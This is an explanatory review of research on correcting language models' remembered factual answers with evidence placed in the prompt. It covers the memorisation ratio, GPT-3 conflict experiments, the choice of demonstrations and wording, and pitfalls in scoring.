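# Updating GPT-3's remembered answers with evidence in the prompt, and retrieving evidence for question answering

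## Background: what a model remembers and what a prompt can tell it

In-context knowledge updating is a way to correct a language model's answers to factual questions without changing the model. The user adds a passage with the correct information to the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. In retrieval-augmented question answering, a program searches a collection such as Wikipedia for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt.

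A language model is a neural network that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is. It learns to do this in pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters) using a very large body of text. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's output. A model that reliably continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has in effect stored the answer in its weights, though nothing in them looks like a list of facts. A user can get the answer out by asking.

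### How facts enter the weights and go out of date

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this storage step by step. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and every 100 steps they added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the facts in that passage jumped, then sank again as training went on with other text. When facts were repeated, the jumps added up, although each was partly lost before the next. This would explain why models are poor at rare facts, since the effect of one mention can fade before another arrives. Models gain and lose real facts in a similar way. A one-billion-parameter model in *LMEnt* (2025) picked up facts in its first 20,000 training steps, then kept learning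 some and losing others.

How well a model remembers a fact therefore depends a good deal on how often its training text repeats it. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) could measure this directly because it used nanochat, a family of small models whose whole pretraining text, about 97 million web documents, is public. The researchers searched those documents for the answers to some 14,000 test questions. Accuracy was more than twice as high when over 50 documents contained the answer as when five or fewer did. When the search found no document with the answer, a 1.9-billion-parameter model got only about 1% of the questions right.

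Much larger models show the same dependence. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Recall tended to be better for recent years, and it reached a good level earlier for more widely reported subjects. Recall of lottery numbers, which people rarely write about more than once, did not fully reach that level for any year.

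In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that a fact a model had acquired for one task was frequently missing on another, and that different tasks relied on different subsets of the parameters for the same fact. In this respect the weights are unlike a database, where every query about a fact draws on the same entry. It is therefore safest to define a remembered answer for a particular question, as the answer a model gives to that question when the prompt contains no passage about it.

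Pretraining also has to stop at some date, and developers seldom keep training a model after its release. *LLMLagBench* (2025) explains that further training is often impractical for large models and that new data can damage what a model has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Each release therefore has a knowledge cutoff, and its training text includes nothing from after that date.

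The resulting errors include answers that expired after the model's cutoff and answers that were already out of date by then. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both from Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model whose cutoff the paper puts at September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model answers Tom Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff but had since been succeeded by Josh Shapiro. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it answers Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff, so newer training text would not necessarily have fixed this error.

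Models are also about as confident in outdated answers as in current ones. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether common measures of a model's certainty could identify facts that had changed since its cutoff. On six open models, these measures scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations scored 0.80 to 0.93, but running it requires access to those activations.

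### Changing the weights, or changing the prompt

The direct way to update a remembered fact is to change the model's weights. Full retraining costs far too much to repeat every time a fact changes, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, which makes small changes to the weights to replace a single fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) lists three drawbacks: an edit can unintentionally change other facts, it can remove rarely mentioned ones, and someone has to work out beforehand which facts need editing.

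Further training on the new fact can leave a model still confirming the old one. Davidson and colleagues taught open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on the same sentences with a different answer. The models now gave the new answer to the open question, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they confirmed both the old and the new. The training sentences did not include a statement that the old answer no longer held, and real news reports rarely include one either.

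Many users cannot attempt any of this, because the company that owns the model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) gave this as a reason for working with the prompt, because OpenAI's GPT-3 was too large and too closed for the editing methods of the time. OpenAI did let customers fine-tune some of its models, which means training them further on the customers' own examples, but it is now ending this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to begin new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

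Anyone who can use a model can write its prompt, however, and a prompt can do more than ask a question. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, made this the model's main selling point. Until then, researchers had usually fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples for each new task. Brown and colleagues instead put a few solved examples, or demonstrations, at the start of the prompt and left the final example for the model to complete. This is few-shot prompting. It changes no weights, and its effect ends with the prompt. They typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, the number that fitted into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). A short prompt of this kind, with passages, might look like this:

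```
Passage: The aorta is the large artery that leaves the heart.
Question: Which artery carries blood from the heart to the body?
Answer: the aorta

Passage: The crew of Apollo 17 left the Moon in December 1972.
Question: When did anyone last walk on the Moon?
Answer: December 1972

Passage: Josh Shapiro succeeded Tom Wolf as governor of
Pennsylvania in January 2023.
Question: Who was governor of Pennsylvania in 2024?
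Answer:
```

The first two blocks are the demonstrations. They set the format, and in both the answer appears in the passage. The third block contains the evidence and the question the user wants answered, and the model writes the text after the last "Answer:".

If a model's remembered answer is Tom Wolf, this prompt creates a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between the remembered answer and the text in the prompt. The update works only if the model gives the passage's answer. Researchers also use the term more broadly. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) includes contradictions between passages in one prompt and inconsistencies inside the weights, which appear when a model's answer to a question changes with the wording.

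Without its three passages, the example would be a closed-book test. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used the term closed-book question answering for tasks where a model receives only the question and must answer from its weights. They fine-tuned their models to do this. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, without fine-tuning, scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with demonstrations in the prompt, and 64.3% with only an instruction. The higher score matched or beat the best fine-tuned closed-book models of the time.

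The usual score for such tests is exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer after minor normalisation. A typical procedure, used in *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), converts the answer to lower case, removes articles, punctuation and repeated spaces, and then compares the two strings. Exact match is quick to compute and consistent, but it rejects some answers that a person would accept. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) records a case in which a model's answer, "the astros", did not match the reference, "the Houston Astros".

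A passage in the prompt can help a model answer a question even when the model has already trained on that passage. Gu and colleagues gave the nanochat models an extract of about 200 words from a pretraining document that contained the answer. Exact match on questions from Google users rose from about 20% to 47% for one model with 1.9 billion parameters, and from 25% to 50% for one with 2.2 billion. Their version of exact match accepts any answer that contains a reference answer. Models with 561 million parameters stayed below 3% even with the passage, since evidence is of little use to a model too weak to extract an answer from it.

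In that experiment the researchers already knew which document held the answer. Ordinary users do not, so they need a retriever, a program that selects passages from a collection for a given question. But *LLMLagBench* notes that even a model with search may fail to detect that a question depends on the date, or the search may return incomplete results.

### The question sets

Six public collections supply most of the questions in the GPT-3 experiments on factual knowledge.

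- Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into Google, with one or more short answers to each.
- SQuAD is a reading-comprehension set in which every answer is a span of words from a Wikipedia passage.
- TriviaQA contains 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, with about six evidence documents per question, according to *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023).
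- HotpotQA asks questions that take at least two steps, so that the answer to one part is necessary for the next.
- FEVER is a fact-checking set, from which Si and colleagues used claims that a model must judge true or false.
- zsRE turns relations between things, such as a person and a birthplace, into questions, and researchers often use it to test knowledge editing.

The questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions make sense without a passage. SQuAD's writers composed their questions while reading a passage, and some are hard to interpret without it. A low closed-book score on SQuAD is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the facts than a low score on the other two datasets.

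### From trained readers to GPT-3

Before few-shot prompting, a typical question-answering system paired a retriever with a reader, a model trained to produce an answer from the retrieved passage. Longpre and colleagues tested the natural assumption that the reader's answer came from the passage. They used counterfactual passages, edited to support a false answer. When one passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, the reader still named Germany as the opponent of the United States in the First World War.

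This mistake was common. Readers built on T5, a Google model, and trained on Natural Questions usually gave the passage's answer no more than half of the time, even though the test used only questions that they had answered correctly with the original passage. Readers trained on a set of news questions gave it even less often. Longpre and colleagues also compared four sizes of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and found that the larger versions gave the remembered answer more often.

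If that trend continued, GPT-3 would be very hard to update. Si and colleagues tested this in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (ICLR 2023). Longpre's readers were smaller models that had learned the task through fine-tuning, often with retrieved passages that did not contain the answer, whereas GPT-3 had only the demonstrations in its prompt. With well-chosen demonstrations, it gave the passage's answer about 85% of the time.

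Si and colleagues use "GPT-3" to mean code-davinci-002 by default, which they also call Codex or GPT 3.5. They picked it because it did best on most of the datasets in their first trials. For comparison, they used text-davinci-001, with 175 billion parameters, and text-curie-001, with 6.7 billion. So the main results do not describe the GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues presented in 2020, and a difference between code-davinci-002 and the other two models is not necessarily due to size.

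Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiments on the original models through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI shut down both text models on 4 January 2024. It lists two shutdown dates for code-davinci-002, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024.

Si and colleagues divided reliability into four parts: generalisation, social bias, calibration and factuality. For generalisation, they asked whether GPT-3 stays accurate on material unlike its demonstrations, and for social bias, whether its answers follow stereotypes about groups such as women or religious minorities. Calibration is how closely a model's stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right. Factuality, the main subject here, includes the work on counterfactual passages, retrieval and questions that need several steps. In an appendix, they also examined whether updating one answer changes unrelated ones. Si and colleagues found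 the results encouraging but told readers not to take them as proof that GPT-3 was reliable enough to deploy.

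## Measuring whether a model gives up a remembered answer

The figure of about 85% for GPT-3 comes from a test in which the model read passages that contradicted answers it had already given correctly from memory. Si and colleagues borrowed the method from Longpre and colleagues and put a closed-book check in front of it. With Longpre's First World War example, the test has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a passage: "Who did the US fight in World War 1?" Keep the question only if the model gives the correct answer, Germany.
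2. Take a passage that contains the correct answer, here one on the American declaration of war in April 1917. Replace every mention of Germany with another entity of the same type, such as Taiwan.
3. Ask the question again, this time with the edited passage in the prompt.
4. Sort the reply. "Germany" counts as retain, "Taiwan" as update, and anything else, such as "Austria", as other.

The false answer stands in for a new fact. It has an advantage over a real change, such as the election of a new governor, because it is very unlikely to have been in the model's training data. A reply of "Taiwan" therefore almost certainly comes from the passage.

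Si and colleagues asked GPT-3 about 36,000 questions from the training part of Natural Questions and 18,000 from that of SQuAD, closed-book and with 16 demonstrations in the prompt. It answered 21,188 (about 59%) and 7,035 (about 39%) of them correctly. Its closed-book scores on the usual test questions from the two sets were lower, at 40.6% and 20.2%. Only the training questions it answered correctly went on to the second step, where the prompt again held 16 demonstrations. The best results came when each demonstration consisted of an edited passage, a question and the substitute answer.

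The swap, called entity substitution, is automatic. Longpre and colleagues used spaCy, an open-source text-processing library, to find questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and dropped the rest. In the standard version, corpus substitution, a program picks a new answer of the same type at random from the correct answers to other questions in the same dataset.

Replacing every mention of the original answer matters because a model can misread a passage that still contains it. Longpre and colleagues' conference poster also shows a passage in which two names are swapped, so that the Seattle SuperSonics beat the Chicago Bulls in the 1996 NBA finals. A model that still answers "Chicago Bulls" may have remembered the result, or it may have misread the sentence, which still mentions the Bulls. If a model answers "Germany" when the passage no longer mentions Germany,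 the answer can only have come from the model's weights.

### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues condense the outcomes into one number, the memorisation ratio:

```
memorisation ratio = retain / (retain + update)
```

In its best result on Natural Questions, GPT-3 retained 4.5% of its answers and updated 85.4%. The ratio is 4.5 / (4.5 + 85.4), or 5.0%, so when the model gave one of the two expected answers, it gave the remembered one about one time in twenty.

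The remaining 10.2% of replies, which matched neither answer, do not enter the formula. For the best model this makes little difference, but for others it makes a great deal, as the results that Si and colleagues printed show:

| Model and questions | Retain | Update | Other | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, Natural Questions | 4.5% | 85.4% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| code-davinci-002, SQuAD | 7.1% | 84.8% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
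| text-davinci-001, Natural Questions | 7.2% | 57.9% | 34.9% | 11.0% |
| text-curie-001, Natural Questions | 14.8% | 40.0% | 45.2% | 26.9% |
| T5 reader, Natural Questions | 20% | 33% | 47% | 30% |

The model text-davinci-001 gave the passage's answer only 57.9% of the time, and most of its failures were replies that matched neither answer. Its ratio of 11.0% is still close to that of code-davinci-002, because the ratio leaves out such replies. The smaller text-curie-001 gave them more often than it gave the passage's answer. The update rate is therefore the better measure of whether an update will work. The ratio is useful for measuring how often the model gives the remembered answer when its reply is one of the two expected answers.

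The memorisation ratio is also easy to misreport. The poster by Longpre and colleagues says that models repeat the original answer "29.5% of time on Natural Questions". In the paper, 29.5% is the memorisation ratio, and at most about 20% of all replies repeated the original answer.

The T5 row in the table contains an error. With 20% retain and 33% update, the formula gives 20/53, or 37.7%, but the table prints 30%. Si and colleagues cannot have been using a different formula, because this one reproduces the printed ratio for all ten of their GPT-3 results to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Swapping the "update" and "other" figures gives 20 / (20 + 47), or 29.9%. The T5 results came from Longpre and colleagues, whose own ratio of 29.5% also supports the 30%. So the two figures are probably in the wrong columns, and the T5 reader gave the passage's answer 47% of the time. That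 would reduce GPT-3's lead over it from 52 percentage points to 38, which is still large.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, raise a more basic objection. The ratio is a single number for a whole model, and researchers compute it only on passages that contradict what the model remembers. It gives no information about which questions the model is easily swayed on, or about what a passage does when it agrees with memory. They propose a susceptibility score for each question:

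```
susceptibility = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, context)
```

Here H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the answer, and the second term is an average over many contexts. A score of zero means that the contexts made no difference. Du and colleagues compared this susceptibility score with a memorisation ratio for each entity, using Pythia-6.9b, an open model. Susceptibility was low for entities with a high ratio, as expected, but ranged from low to high for entities with a low ratio. The ratio does not distinguish between a model abandoning an answer it had given a high probability and abandoning one it had rated only slightly more probable than several others.

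### Longpre's results for T5 readers

Longpre and colleagues trained each T5 reader on questions paired with the top passage from a retriever. For the test, they bypassed the retriever and gave the reader either the original passage or its edited version. They kept only the questions that the reader answered correctly with the original passage. This filter is weaker than a closed-book check, because a reader can find the answer in the passage without remembering it.

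That difference probably explains much of the pattern in their results. For a reader trained on Natural Questions, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on its training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers appeared in the training set, 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not, and 9.3% on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. The last two ratios were probably low because the reader had taken most of those answers from the original passages and had no remembered answer to give when the passages changed, not because it followed evidence more closely. All four ratios were measured before Longpre and colleagues added swapped passages to the training data, which brought the ratios close to zero. On some question sets, readers trained on NewsQA gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

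The conflict also tended to lower the reader's confidence in its answer. On its training questions, confidence was lower with the edited passage than with the original in 74% of cases, and in 87% of the cases where the reply was classed as "other".

Longpre and colleagues ran a version with no conflict to find out how much of this was due to the conflict and how much to the editing. In alias substitution, the new answer is another name for the old one, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", so either is correct. The reader still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time on questions it had answered correctly before the edit. Some "other" replies in any such test are therefore not caused by a conflict with the model's memory.

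A reader that can answer only by copying words from the passage had a negligible memorisation ratio. This was almost guaranteed, because the swap removes the original answer from the text. Yet at least 15% of its replies were "other", with 27% on NewsQA.

What were these other answers? Longpre and colleagues sorted samples of 40 by hand:

| Kind of answer | Corpus substitution, T5 | Alias substitution, T5 | Corpus substitution, copying reader |
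|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer in another form | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| The substitute in another form | 5 | – | 10 |
| A different correct answer | 5 | 1 | – |
| Unrelated words from the passage | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| An answer not in the passage | 19 | 6 | – |
| Unclassified | 1 | 6 | – |

Nearly half of the T5 reader's "other" answers under corpus substitution were invented. Given a passage saying that the name El Pollo Loco means "Chile", the reader translated it as "the oiled bird", when the right answer was "The Crazy Chicken". But 8 of the 40 answers were retained or updated answers that exact match missed, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". With aliases, the number of missed answers was 16 of 40.

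Four answers in the copying reader's column were forms of the original answer, which it can only have copied from the edited passages. The swap evidently missed some mentions, perhaps because the passage used a shorter or different form of the name. In such cases, a "retained" answer doesn't prove that a model answered from memory.

### Correct answers that are guesses

Si and colleagues assumed that GPT-3 had memorised a fact if it answered the question correctly closed-book. But a model can also guess correctly, and a guess is easy to give up. The more correct guesses are counted as memorised facts, the higher the update rate will probably be, even though a model that drops a guess hasn't given up anything it knew.

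For multiple-choice questions there is a standard correction. *CLADE* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on which of five diseases a drug treats, in cases where the drug's Wikipedia article does not name the disease. The model chose correctly 25.1% of the time, against 20% for pure chance. If k is the share of facts it knows and c the chance rate, then

```
k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c) = (0.251 − 0.200) / (1 − 0.200) ≈ 6.4%
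```

The model knew only about 6% of the facts, and so roughly three quarters of its correct choices were luck.

Pure luck matters less for the open questions in Natural Questions, which have far more than five possible answers, but educated guesses are harder to rule out. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that correctly completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may know where Lindgren was born, or it may only have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. They re-examined 1,209 facts that researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, because it completed them correctly. In 510 cases, the model had probably relied on such a shortcut. They also classed 365 facts as too obscure for the model to have memorised, based on how often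 people look up the subject on Wikipedia. Even if the two groups overlap completely, they include over 40% of the facts the model supposedly knew.

Rewording the question helps rule out some guesses. Saynova and colleagues counted a prediction as confident only if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. A random guess will seldom pass this test, but a guess based on how a name sounds can, because the name is the same in every paraphrase. So they also added separate filters for names and for other surface cues.

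Another remedy is to ask the same question many times. *When to Trust Context* (2025) randomly samples 32 closed-book answers to each question and calculates the share that are correct. It uses this share to sort facts into four grades, including "highly known" (at least 85%) and "maybe known" (between 30% and 85%). Reporting the results of a conflict test by grade would show whether a model updates only the answers it was already unsure of.

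### Facts the model never stored

A model may have a low retain rate because it never knew the facts, rather than because the passage overrode its remembered answers. The closed-book filter is meant to rule this out, but not every study uses one. Studies without it can instead test the same facts without a conflicting passage and report how many the model recalls.

*Memory vs. Context?* did this for 31 open models and six kinds of fact, including capital cities, official languages and book authors. Its conflict prompts look like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". In the baseline, the model completes a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is", with no false statement in the prompt. Recall rose with model size, from 13% to 53% across the Pythia models and from 28% to 64% across the Qwen3 base models.

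In the baseline without conflict, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author of a book 0% of the time, so they had no remembered answer to give up. The smaller models' almost never giving the remembered author under conflict therefore does not show that they followed the prompt faithfully. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the answers in the baseline, so their behaviour under conflict does reflect a competition between memory and prompt.

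However, a model may have stored something about an answer it fails to produce. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the true author and a randomly chosen wrong one, the models gave the true author the higher probability at least half of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the weights favour the correct answer, although chance alone would give half. *Inside-Out* (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question and found that a correct answer was often among them even though the model did not pick it out, but notes that some of these correct answers may also be guesses.

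The baseline is also only a rough guide when its wording differs from the conflict test's, as it did here for capitals. In one model, rewording the question changed the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. Asking exactly the same question with and without the passage is safest.

### Deciding which answer the model gave

Exact match causes errors at both stages of the test. At the closed-book stage, it discards questions that the model answered correctly in an unexpected form. At the conflict stage, it misclassifies some retained and updated answers as "other", as Longpre's samples show.

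One way around this is to ignore the written reply and compare the probabilities the model gives to the two expected answers. *Memory vs. Context?* tried both methods. Their estimates of how often models kept the remembered answer had a correlation of about 0.98, but the correlation was only about 0.73 for how often models gave the passage's answer. The second was lower mainly because models sometimes wrote a third answer, which the probability comparison can't record.

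Accepting any reply that contains a reference answer is more forgiving, but a reply may contain both the remembered answer and the one in the passage. "The passage says Taiwan, but the United States fought Germany" would count as both an update and a retained answer, so the scoring program needs a rule for such cases.

Recent studies often use a second language model as a judge. Gu and colleagues scored answers both by string matching and with a judge that was given the reply and the accepted answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests whether models remember obscure facts with several verified accounts, uses a judge because a model can express the same fact in different words. The judge distinguishes complete recall, partial recall and failure, and a single wrong answer counts as failure. Conflict tests could use a similar distinction, since swapping one correct answer in a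 passage does not make the others wrong. In Longpre's sample, 5 of the 40 "other" answers were correct but not listed in the dataset. One question asked where a woman named Abby went to college. The edit had changed Louisiana State to Canberra, but the passage also mentioned her master's degree from Georgia State, and the reader answered Georgia State.

### Passages that stop making sense

A program that distinguishes only five types of entity will sometimes produce nonsense. "3.2 million" and "1000 sq metres" both count as numbers, so one of Longpre and colleagues' edited passages states that the United States has "1000 sq metres farmers". The reader answered with the number of agricultural workers from the same sentence, which is arguably reasonable given that the passage makes no sense. Longpre and colleagues also deliberately substituted answers of the wrong type, and found that the reader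 was then more likely to give its remembered answer for some combinations of types, especially when a name replaced a number.

To check the quality of the ordinary swaps, the researchers had people rate 80 to 100 Natural Questions passages of each kind. The raters judged whether the new answer fitted the passage grammatically and marked the words that answered the question. With corpus substitution, 84% of the passages were fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and the raters marked the intended answer in 82%, compared with 91% of the originals. When the researchers instead chose substitutes by popularity from Wikidata, a public database of entities, 98% of the passages were fluent and the raters marked the intended answer in 87%.

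These ratings help in interpreting GPT-3's 85.4%, because Si and colleagues used the same kind of swap. The comparison is loose because the human sample was small, and GPT-3 saw 16 demonstrations and was asked only questions it had already answered correctly. Still, if people find the intended answer about four times in five, a model cannot be expected to reach 100%, and some of GPT-3's failures are probably caused by the passages.

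Researchers still use entity substitution on current models, but take more care to keep the altered text consistent. *MemoReason* (2026) generates documents from templates whose rules must still hold after names are swapped, and tests how well models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B, reason about those documents. It varies the share of real names replaced with fictitious ones. Accuracy fell as the share rose towards half, then partly recovered as the documents became entirely fictitious. A mixture of familiar names and false statements about them seems harder for models than an entirely fictitious document. Longpre's method produces such a mixture because it changes one name and leaves the rest of the passage as it was.

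## Choosing examples and wording that make the model answer from the passage

GPT-3's update rate of 85.4% on Natural Questions depended heavily on the demonstrations in the prompt. Si and colleagues ran the same conflict test with four kinds of demonstration, and with two of them the model gave the passage's answer only about a quarter of the time.

### Four formats for the demonstrations

Each prompt held 16 randomly chosen demonstrations in a single format, followed by the test question and its edited passage. The formats differed in whether the demonstrations included a passage and whether their answers were true. For a question about Cairo, they would look like this:

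```
QUESTION AND TRUE ANSWER
Question: Which river flows through Cairo?
Answer: the Nile

TRUE PASSAGE, QUESTION AND TRUE ANSWER
Passage: Cairo, the capital of Egypt, lies on the Nile.
Question: Which river flows through Cairo?
Answer: the Nile

QUESTION AND SWAPPED ANSWER
Question: Which river flows through Cairo?
Answer: the Danube

EDITED PASSAGE, QUESTION AND SWAPPED ANSWER
Passage: Cairo, the capital of Egypt, lies on the Danube.
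Question: Which river flows through Cairo?
Answer: the Danube
```

These are the results for code-davinci-002:

| Questions | Demonstrations | Retain | Update | Other | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Question, true answer | 60.8% | 25.8% | 13.4% | 70.2% |
| Natural Questions | True passage, question, true answer | 59.1% | 25.4% | 15.5% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | Question, swapped answer | 10.4% | 56.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
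| Natural Questions | Edited passage, question, swapped answer | 4.5% | 85.4% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| SQuAD | Question, true answer | 58.0% | 29.1% | 12.9% | 66.6% |
| SQuAD | True passage, question, true answer | 32.8% | 52.9% | 14.3% | 38.2% |
| SQuAD | Question, swapped answer | 15.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% | 24.3% |
| SQuAD | Edited passage, question, swapped answer | 7.1% | 84.8% | 8.1% | 7.8% |

On Natural Questions, adding true passages to the demonstrations made no difference. The low update rate therefore can't be explained by the model ignoring the test passage simply because the 16 demonstrations had none. Swapping the answers without adding passages raised the update rate by 31 percentage points. Swapping the answers and adding matching passages raised it by 60 points, far more than the two changes did separately.

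The demonstrations with swapped answers and no passages are just 16 wrong answers in a row, but they still cut the retain rate on Natural Questions from 60.8% to 10.4%. About a third of the replies then matched neither the remembered answer nor the replacement. The model had apparently learned not to give its remembered answer, without learning where to find the replacement. When the demonstrations also included the edited passages, the share of replies matching neither answer fell to 10.2%.

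### Why true passages helped on SQuAD but not on Natural Questions

This is probably because a true passage often agrees with what the model already remembers. If GPT-3 remembers that Cairo is on the Nile, the answer in the demonstration could come from either the passage or memory, so the example doesn't show which to use when they disagree. A passage edited to put Cairo on the Danube removes the ambiguity, because the answer "the Danube" can only come from the passage.

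Si and colleagues did not test this interpretation, but it fits the difference between the two datasets. GPT-3 had answered only about 39% of the SQuAD questions correctly closed-book, against 59% for Natural Questions, so it probably could not have answered roughly ten of the 16 SQuAD examples from memory. Those examples show that the answer comes from the passage, even though everything in them is true. Some SQuAD questions also make little sense without their passage, which may be a further hint to use it.

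This explanation is probably incomplete, however. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3 also did not know the answers to six or seven of the Natural Questions examples, yet the update rate did not change. Six or seven may have been too few, or the model may have known some of the answers but worded them in a way that exact match scoring marked wrong. A direct test would build every demonstration from a true passage about a fact that the model gets wrong closed-book, so the prompt would contain no false statements. If the explanation is right, these demonstrations should work nearly as well as edited passages.

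### Changing the question: Bob's opinion

Demonstrations take up space and someone has to prepare them, so changing the wording would be more convenient if it had the same effect. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared several wordings on text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They used Natural Questions passages edited with Longpre's method and kept only the 2,773 questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage.

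Their templates are short. The words in braces stand for the material that changes with each question:

```
BASE
{passage}
Q: {question}?
A:

ATTRIBUTED
{passage}
Q: {question} based on the given text?
A:

INSTRUCTED
Instruction: {instruction}
{passage}
Q: {question}?
A:

OPINION-BASED
Bob said, "{passage}"
Q: {question} in Bob's opinion?
A:
```

For multiple-choice questions, the options go before the final "A:". A program wrote the instructions by giving a language model a few solved examples, asking it for instructions that would produce those answers, and keeping the candidate that scored best on a separate set of questions. For Natural Questions, the best-scoring instruction was "read the given information and answer the corresponding question", which doesn't mention memory or conflicts.

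The prompt asks for Bob's opinion because a factual question usually has one correct answer, which a model may recall, while nobody can know Bob's opinion without reading what he said. Zhou and colleagues always used the name Bob but note that other names could work as well.

They also tested demonstrations with true passages and with counterfactual ones. Si and colleagues had drawn their demonstrations at random, but Zhou and colleagues picked the examples most similar to each test question. To do this, they used a smaller language model to turn every example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared these lists with the one for the test question. A prompt held up to 16 demonstrations, depending on how many fitted. The memorisation ratios were:

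| Wording | No demonstrations | True demonstrations | Counterfactual demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| Attributed | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Instructed | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Opinion-based | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Opinion-based with instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Without demonstrations, changing the wording reduced the ratio from 35.2% to 9.1% and raised the share of replies containing the passage's answer from 59.0% to 79.1%. Even adding the phrase "based on the given text" halved the ratio. Counterfactual demonstrations with the base wording did slightly better than the best wording alone, reducing the ratio to 7.0%. With these demonstrations in the prompt, there was little room for better wording to reduce the ratio further, though combining everything gave the lowest ratio, 3.0%, and the highest update rate, 90.9%.

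True demonstrations made text-davinci-003 worse than no demonstrations. Si and colleagues could not have seen this, because all their prompts contained demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that because Natural Questions is mostly about well-known facts from Wikipedia, a model can learn from the examples to answer without the passage. True demonstrations slightly helped Llama-2-7B-chat, a much smaller open model, lowering the ratio from 44.6% to 41.1%. Counterfactual demonstrations lowered it to 8.4%, and adding the opinion and instruction wording lowered it further to 5.2%.

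In one of the paper's examples, the edited passage still contains a clue to the original answer. It states that a performer called Bosco headlined the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show, but it also mentions *Joanne*, an album by the real performer, Lady Gaga. The model answered "Lady Gaga" with the base, attributed and instructed wordings, and "Bosco" with the opinion-based wording.

But the opinion-based wording also changes the question. A model can correctly report that Bob thinks Bosco performed and still treat Lady Gaga as the performer elsewhere. This doesn't matter for extracting information from a document. If the user wants the model to adopt a new fact and reason from it, though, a low memorisation ratio on questions about what Bob thinks is weaker evidence of success. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a model could use the updated answer to work through questions that take several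 steps.

### What a model may learn from counterfactual demonstrations

The demonstrations could improve the scores without making the model read more carefully, for example by showing how long an answer should be. With the base wording and no demonstrations, 59.0% of text-davinci-003's replies contained the passage's answer, but only 6.2% matched it exactly. Counterfactual demonstrations raised exact matches to 80.2%. Most of that gain probably comes from format, since true demonstrations also raised exact matches, to 35.1%, while making the model less likely to give the passage's answer. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in the memorisation ratio by counting any reply that contains one of the two answers.

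A more worrying possibility is that the model learns to avoid true answers. The results from Si's prompts with swapped answers and no passages show that GPT-3 can learn something like this. It also copied a pattern in the answers in a test of social bias. When Si and colleagues used eight demonstrations about ambiguous situations, all with a neutral answer such as "Cannot be determined", the model answered 99.9% of ambiguous questions correctly. On questions that the text did answer, its accuracy was 13.2%, compared with 76.0% when the demonstrations were a balanced mixture.

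Zhou and colleagues ran a check that makes this explanation unlikely for demonstrations with edited passages. They kept the counterfactual demonstrations but gave the model the original, true passage for the test question. A model that had learned to avoid the truth should have done badly, but 93.6% of the model's replies contained the true answer, about the same as with true demonstrations (93.2%) or none (92.1%).

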